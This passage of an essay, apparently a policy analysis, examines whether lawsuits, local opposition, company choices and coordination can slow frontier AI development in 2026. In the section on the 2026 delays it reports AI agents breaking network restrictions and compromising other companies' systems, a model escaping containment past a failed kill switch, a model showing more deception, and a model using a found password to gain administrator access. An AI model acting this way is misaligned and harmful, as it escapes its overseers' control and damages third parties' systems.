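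In July 2026 the court approved Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, which implies about 500,000 works. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful copying, so a defeat at trial could in theory have cost $75 billion. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent more than $1.5 billion on capital investment on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

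A small company may not survive the cost of being sued. ROSS Intelligence built a search tool for lawyers and trained it with material based on about 25,000 summaries from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed the following year, blaming the cost of the case. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled that the copying was not fair use. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court reasoned that ROSS meant to replace Westlaw, could have trained on the freely available judgments instead, and had harmed a growing market for licensing the summaries as training data.

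Thomson Reuters's lawsuit against ROSS removed one competitor but did not keep AI out of legal research. In 2023 Thomson Reuters paid $650 million for Casetext, another start-up that used AI to help lawyers. The Third Circuit distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI because the tool could not write anything new. It left open whether a copyright owner's lost licence fees should count against a company whose model can write new text.

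The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including ones brought by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. In September 2026 parties to the case asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial, and in November he allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The US Justice Department has argued that training a model able to generate original responses is a transformative use, which favours the developers, so in Frey's terms the government has so far taken their side.

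Even if copyright owners won, developers would usually just have to pay them. With frontier training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, a licence fee equal to 10 per cent of training costs would set back a developer with a fixed spending plan by about four weeks, and a fee equal to the full training cost would set it back by about six and a half months. Either fee would cause a single delay, as a pause would. Judges could set developers back further by ordering them to destroy models, but Anthropic's settlement required it to destroy only the pirated files. Developers could also train in countries with looser rules, such as Japan, whose law has broadly permitted training on copyrighted work since 2019.

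### Residents who refuse data centres

Residents have a stronger position than writers because a data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection in a particular place. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted at least 48 projects worth $156 billion that opponents blocked or stalled in 2025 (Lichtenberg, *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*, 2026). It counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026 (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026). The count for the next three months was 45 projects worth $68 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion*, 2026).

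Many of those projects may still go ahead after a delay, so cancellations are a stricter test. They have also risen, from six in 2024 to at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put their value at $260 billion by the end of September, about half of it in the third quarter. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports a much lower estimate for that quarter from Relae, another tracker, which found 16 cancelled projects worth $64 billion. Local governments refused seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

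Heatmap News compares its total with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend in 2026. The comparison probably overstates the damage, because a planned investment may cover several years and a company can often build elsewhere. Developers also propose more than they will build. In August the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record peak demand (National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*). The head of the state's utility regulator had by then said that much of this demand would never materialize. But Heatmap News considers its total an undercount, since developers disclose the cost of only about 60 per cent of projects.

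How much opposition to new sites slows AI depends on whether companies are short of chips or of places to put them. In May 2026 the credit-rating agency Moody's considered chip shortages the more urgent constraint, according to Lichtenberg. While chips are scarcer, a company that loses one site can send its chips to another and lose little. If sites were the main constraint and opposition eliminated a fifth of all new capacity, capacity that doubles every nine months would fall about three months behind. The delay would grow only if opponents stopped a growing share each year.

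Local opposition doesn't always succeed. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later. Developers have also started suing when their projects are refused, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. But lawsuits are slow. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers* reports that Amazon gave up plans for four data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, in October 2026, and that one of its vice presidents said the company preferred an agreement to costly litigation.

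Many residents object to data centres because of higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and companies can pay to reduce all three. Some already offer to cover the cost of new power lines or generate their own electricity. President Trump has said that opposing communities "want to end up being backwards and poor", but he has also called on developers to pay residents a dividend. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), a House committee voted 52 to 0 in July for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades. Such payments would make AI more expensive but remove some of the reasons residents object.

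State governments have begun to take the residents' side. In July 2026 New York paused state permits for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more. In Texas, where many more companies want to build, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit in August, and the grid operator stopped approving power for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Abbott halted environmental permits in September, and they resumed in November, but by 28 November nobody had announced an end to the grid pause.

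Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt all data-centre approvals until the legislature passes new laws, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*. A statewide ban would be much harder to avoid than a town's refusal, though companies could still look for sites in other states or abroad. A large site takes about two years to build, so most of the computing capacity lost to new refusals in Texas would have opened in 2028 or later.

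## Would an AI company slow down on its own?

Writers and residents can make AI more expensive or push it elsewhere, but developers decide how fast to improve their models. A developer can postpone a training run without a new law or a rival's consent, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Whether developers would hold back long enough to matter depends on how much they would lose by doing so.

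AI companies have commercial reasons not to slow down. A company that moves fast gains customers and investors, while most of the damage from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that a few unrestrained companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes. DuPont eventually gave up CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. Anthropic earns substantially all of its revenue from AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

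### Why each company keeps going

Suppose two companies share a market worth 10 units. If they move at the same speed, each earns 5. If one races while the other slows, the racer earns 8 and the other 2. Racing also makes a serious accident more likely, so each company that races lowers both companies' expected earnings by 2.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
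| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A gets a payoff of 6 by racing and 5 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 5 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless.

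In June 2026 Anthropic said a worldwide slowdown in AI development would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

The result depends on how much harm the companies expect. Suppose the first company to race causes each company an expected loss of 4 and the second adds only 1, because a single uncontrolled AI system would do most of the damage. Racing alone now brings 4, which is less than the 5 from slowing together, so a company that trusts its rival to slow will slow too. If it expects the rival to race, it will also race, because it would get nothing by racing but lose 2 by slowing. The obstacle is then mistrust, which companies can reduce by letting others check what they do.

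The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more general model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the players' beliefs, both pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The more the players think the winner will gain, the less room there is for agreement. Amodei has said Anthropic would stop if it came to think AI could not be built safely, which in this model means he would stop if he believed the expected loss was larger.

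### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how far n teams would cut precautions in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting precautions.

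A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e · s, so the cut gains it e · s · d/μ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and its AI is now riskier by d, which costs it d/n. The gain and the cost balance when

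s = μ / (n · e)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to fewer precautions.

Now suppose every team knows every team's capability, and e is 1. The leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead, or the second team could overtake it by taking fewer. When μ is 1, the best of n teams leads the second by 1/(n + 1) on average. The table shows the chance of disaster in both cases, with e and μ set to 1.

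| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

In the model, information about rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is only just ahead also knows that taking precautions could make it lose. This is a drawback of having outsiders publish how fast each developer is moving, as METR did for Anthropic. But the model does not include information about rivals' precautions, and its teams cannot make agreements, so it is not an argument against inspectors who check whether developers keep their safety promises.

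The model makes the race look worse than it is in some ways. It assumes a single winner, but AI companies sell a new model every few months and can lose customers over an unsafe one. It also assumes that every precaution slows a company down. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a developer can take compute for safety work from serving customers rather than from research. The company then loses sales, but its new models aren't delayed.

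Gan also cites the accounts of one frontier developer, which spent at least 73 per cent of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that at that share, slowing research is the cheaper way to free compute for safety. However, the model is too optimistic in assuming that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is. A team that underestimates the danger would cut more corners than the table suggests.

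### The money behind the race

The technology news site The Information estimates that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026 (cited in Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). Other estimates differ mainly in which contracts they count. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion whatever happens, and that the total could nearly double if it included planned contracts and ones Anthropic could cancel. That would be close to the roughly $800 billion that thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arrived at from the company's share prospectus.

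The $417 billion in commitments equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. Anthropic's revenue then rose to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and at that pace the sum equals about six years of revenue. Anthropic can afford the commitments if its revenue keeps growing, but they become alarming if growth stops. Under its agreement with Musk's SpaceXAI alone, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That is more than half of its monthly revenue in the third quarter.

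Growth, in turn, depends on new models. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If the company released nothing for six months while its rivals carried on, it would be selling only models old enough that customers have usually switched to newer ones.

Anthropic could easily afford to wait six weeks, but its contracts would make a pause of a year or two very hard to survive without help from its creditors or a matching pause by its rivals. At the end of June, it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly everything it had ever raised. It raised another $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, the largest on record. Six weeks of payments to SpaceXAI come to a little over $4 billion.

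Anthropic's shareholders can't do much to make it move faster. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh investors' financial interests against the public good. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the company told investors that its decisions might conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, so they had warning that it might give up profits for safety.

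But Anthropic gave investors reasons to expect speed. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the only step Anthropic commits to taking on its own is admitting outside evaluators, and it treats the rest of pacing as something the whole industry must do. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at "closing the loop", meaning using its models to build better ones. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu said that Anthropic wanted investors' money to make AI more independent of people, even though it admits that its safety work might not keep up.

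### Can a company's structure protect restraint?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. When it needed more money, it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, capped investors' returns and left the non-profit's board in control. The board had no duty to make money for investors, so on paper it could have stopped the company at any time.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

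The OpenAI crisis showed that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive gives it little control if the staff can leave and take the company's value with them. Directors who wanted to stop a profitable training run would face the same threat. The crisis was an imperfect test of whether a board can slow AI down, though, because the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, according to a law firm that later investigated for OpenAI.

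OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation with no cap on investors' returns, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Foundation still appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general also insisted that the directors consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security matters, and that a safety committee keep the power to halt releases.

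Anthropic created its own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have gone and their share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

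These arrangements protect Anthropic's leaders from investors much better than they protect the public from those leaders. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and the trustees are capable of overseeing a company but are not a body designed to judge AI safety. A trustee who wanted to stop the founders would also have to win over staff who joined the company because of them. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity, which weakens their financial incentive to race, but their belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in front could push them to race even if they owned no shares.

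### Promises and what became of them

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels based on those of biological laboratories, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. A level 2 model's advice on making biological weapons is unreliable or no better than a web search, while a level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make them.

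The policy had some effect. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be close to level 3. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that Amodei delayed the release by almost a week for extra tests, although competitors were about to launch and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. The tests showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared. When Claude Opus 4 came closer to level 3 that May, Anthropic released it with the level 3 safeguards.

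Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors raced ahead. The company now promised to delay development only if it was both leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and to try to match or exceed its competitors' safety work. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of complaints, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

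Anthropic gave up the promise at about the time that keeping it might have become expensive, as we would expect from the payoff table. Kaplan's reason also fits the table, since a company that slows alone gets the worst result and doesn't stop its rival from racing. But this was equally true in 2023, so either Anthropic had not thought it through then, or it had hoped that other companies and governments would follow.

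In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every other frontier developer verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog post by a software developer, argues that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge because at least one company will always refuse. That may be right, but a sincere company that didn't trust its competitors to slow down would also make a conditional offer, so the offer alone doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive.

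OpenAI wrote a similar escape clause into its Preparedness Framework, its policy on which safeguards its models need. Under the April 2025 version, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful company could lower the standard for all of them.

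The broadest promise was made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more signed later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

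By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025. xAI produced a draft for the Paris summit that applied only to future models, missed its own May deadline for a final version and published one in August. That month, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The British government, which had organised the signing with South Korea, had no power to punish anyone.

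Publishing a document is easier than keeping the Seoul promise's commitment to refuse to build a profitable model. That commitment is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's version 3 and OpenAI's clause, which both make the decision depend partly on what competitors do.

Promises of money and compute have been no more reliable. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. The team meant to use it broke up in May 2024 when its leaders resigned, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share.

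### The delays of 2026

Yet in 2026 developers slowed down, though no promise clearly required them to. OpenAI slowed first, after agents in its internal tests broke through network restrictions and compromised parts of its own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

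In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models much more closely, which adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by the work it monitors. Even if a developer needed 20 per cent more compute for all its work, compute growth of 5-fold a year would make up for it in about six weeks.

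The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in its internet filter, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only after adding safeguards, according to Report's *Axios* (2026).

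OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, or how well a model follows what people want. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that the model showed higher levels of deception. Cancelling a nearly finished model costs more than postponing one, though OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

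Anthropic suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments in August, and later resumed most of them. By late October it had also decided to delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Diario TI lists further steps, including moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow. Amodei described these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

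For each delay, the table gives the factor by which a developer's time horizon would have grown if all its progress had not stopped. The last column assumes that METR's 89-day trend has since become twice as fast, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests.

| Length of delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (OpenAI in August) | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
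| 6 weeks (Anthropic's next model) | 1.15 | 1.39 | 1.91 |
| 90 days (longest initial wait Amodei proposes for a law) | 1.34 | 2.02 | 4.00 |

A six-week delay sets a developer back nearly one doubling on the fastest trend and about a fifth of one on the slowest. The real losses are smaller because progress did not stop. Anthropic's researchers could still improve their methods and train existing models further while its next model was on hold. The company released the new models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

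The 14-day wait probably delays Anthropic by much less than 14 days. METR's estimates imply that without any help from AI, Anthropic would still progress at about 63 per cent of its present speed (1.2 divided by 1.9), so 14 days without AI would set it back about five days. The actual delay is shorter because Anthropic keeps using its previous models. By the same reasoning, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would cause a delay of at most 22 to 33 days per generation. He concedes that Anthropic's own wait is far shorter than the one he proposes for everybody.

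### Why did they slow down?

Sceptics have suggested that the companies paused because they had little choice, rather than out of caution. OpenAI paused after its models had attacked another company's systems, much as a chemical plant shuts down after a leak. A company in that position may be unable to continue safely, or may fear lawsuits and regulators if it does. The pauses are still evidence that developers will stop for some dangers. But they came after harm had already happened, and people who fear losing control of AI worry that the first serious failure might be too large to respond to.

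Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though the company's prospectus discloses that four of its models had reached external computer systems during safety tests after a testing partner mistakenly left internet access on. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes one model that found a stored password and gained administrator access to a third party's system. But Amodei had argued in September that every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it, which implies that a company doesn't need its own accident before slowing down.

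Others see the delay as marketing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October as a risk to revenue, but five weeks later, after the listing, Amodei presented it as leadership. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but doubts that it cost much.

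Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but the rise is weak evidence about what investors thought of the delay. Funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy the stock at that day's close, and investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

The listing could also have influenced the earlier call for a slowdown. Karpf observed in September that Amodei, who was asking everyone to slow down, ran the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that froze everybody's position would suit the leader. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found readings of the September essay that ranged from a marketing ploy to a proposal that didn't go nearly far enough. He took Amodei at his word and looked for problems in the plan itself, which is more useful because outsiders can't settle the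 question of motive.

A company's actions when restraint hurts its business are better evidence. Anthropic held Mythos back from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei says this probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. It has also refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies. thezvi agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot through such decisions, but thinks circumstances forced several of them. On the other side, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote on X that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted did none of what Amodei's essay recommends (Common Dreams, 2026). Calvin's list includes the company's enormous chip deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research.

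Anthropic's broader defence is what it calls the race to the top. Amodei argues that careful practices spread because companies compete for staff, customers and good press. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Staff have also pushed for more caution in public. Days before Amodei's September essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives.

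There is some evidence that rivals follow a company's example on safety. When Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, Altman promised the same for OpenAI within days. But thezvi thinks neither company has fully delivered, because each has trade secrets to protect. He also objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to matter, which pushes its rivals to go faster as well as to be more careful. Amodei acknowledges this tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff.

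A developer gives up some privacy and staff time when it invites evaluators in, but it loses part of its lead when it delays a model. Competition for recruits is therefore much less likely to spread delays. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". OpenAI reached a similar view from its own pause. According to A News, it cites the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be careful without losing ground.

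## Could rival AI companies slow down together?

OpenAI wants common standards, and Anthropic has offered to slow down if every rival verifiably does the same. If both companies mean it, they face an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each company would rather slow down than race, as long as it is sure enough that the others will slow down too.

Suppose companies A and B both expect serious harm from a race, so that slowing together pays each of them more than racing alone.

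| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will slow. A does better by slowing when

5p − 2(1 − p) > 4p

which simplifies to p > 2/3. A company that is 60 per cent sure of its rival will therefore race, even though it would prefer that both slowed. Larger groups make this harder. If A has four rivals, thinks each is 90 per cent likely to slow, and expects a single racer to do as much harm as B would, the chance that all four slow is only 66 per cent, so A races.

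Promises do little to raise p. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in games like this one, B gains when A slows down, whether or not B plans to do the same. B would therefore make the same promise either way, so A learns little from it. Inspections and penalties work better because they change the payoffs.

| Arrangement | How sure A must be that B will slow |
|---|---|
| Promises alone | 67% |
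| Inspectors expose a racer early, so A loses 0.5 instead of 2 | 33% |
| Any company that races pays a penalty of 1 | 33% |
| Inspectors and penalty together | A slows whatever it expects |

The payoffs are invented, but many other payoffs produce the same pattern. Inspectors also need something to measure, so the companies must first agree on what counts as racing.

### What may competitors agree on?

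An agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. The US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing and agreements to limit output regardless of their benefits, and judge most other agreements by their effect on competition.

Safety is a poor defence to an antitrust charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978 and told the engineers to take such arguments to Congress. Regulators have also pursued companies for jointly holding back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European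 Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. AI companies could argue that they would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than a remedy, as the car makers did, but they would have little precedent to rely on.

Companies can still write safety standards together through an open process, share safety research and lobby jointly for a law. Each can also decide on its own to copy a rival's policy. Public offers to slow down if others do are riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against firms that merely invited a rival to collude, including the truck-rental company U-Haul in 2010.

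The government can remove much of the legal risk. The Justice Department can state in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an agreement, though private plaintiffs could still sue for triple damages. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they coordinate under government supervision. Makers and distributors of medical supplies used it during the COVID-19 pandemic.

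### From Amodei's essay to the White House accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the danger.

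Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give a permanent team of outside evaluators the same access as an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei called the evaluators the key to making any promise of pacing verifiable, and the assurance game also suggests that verification matters. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. In a later passage, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he urged companies to set standards together voluntarily while they waited for slower legislation.

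Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon expressed support, but their commitments varied widely. Altman agreed with pacing and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reasonably did not count as an endorsement of the full plan. Karpf objected to the premise that AI companies should be allowed to police themselves at all.

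On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. The one-page document has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution".

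The signatories committed their companies to four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix any problems

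They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law. The accord improves on separate company policies because it commits rivals to the same structure, but it doesn't commit them to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, until the meetings produce standards, its own tests.

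LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for "human-centred" AI, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

### Limits measured by perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works.

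Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the correct next tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 per cent. Multiplied together these make 0.1, so the perplexity is the cube root of 10, or about 2.15. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. Developers usually quote the logarithm of this number, here 0.77, and call it the loss.

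Companies measure a model's loss at the end of pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning in which it learns to predict large amounts of text and code. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, this loss, expressed as log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability its models typically assigned to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47 per cent. Nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level, though the steps look small. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about half.

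This unpredictability is his best argument for the measure. A test of hacking skill covers only hacking, while a limit on perplexity would also cover dangers that nobody has thought to test for. It would also account for better algorithms, which a limit on compute would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

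Altman and Brockman built on the idea on 30 November. They called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI also wants the standards to allow for different technical approaches, and concedes that interpreting the standards will always take some judgement. That room for judgement weakens an assurance game, because a company that wants to race will interpret the rules in its own favour and its rivals will expect it to.

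Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about and that labs test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. OpenAI's figures come from predicting its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. He also acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

### Kaplan's objections

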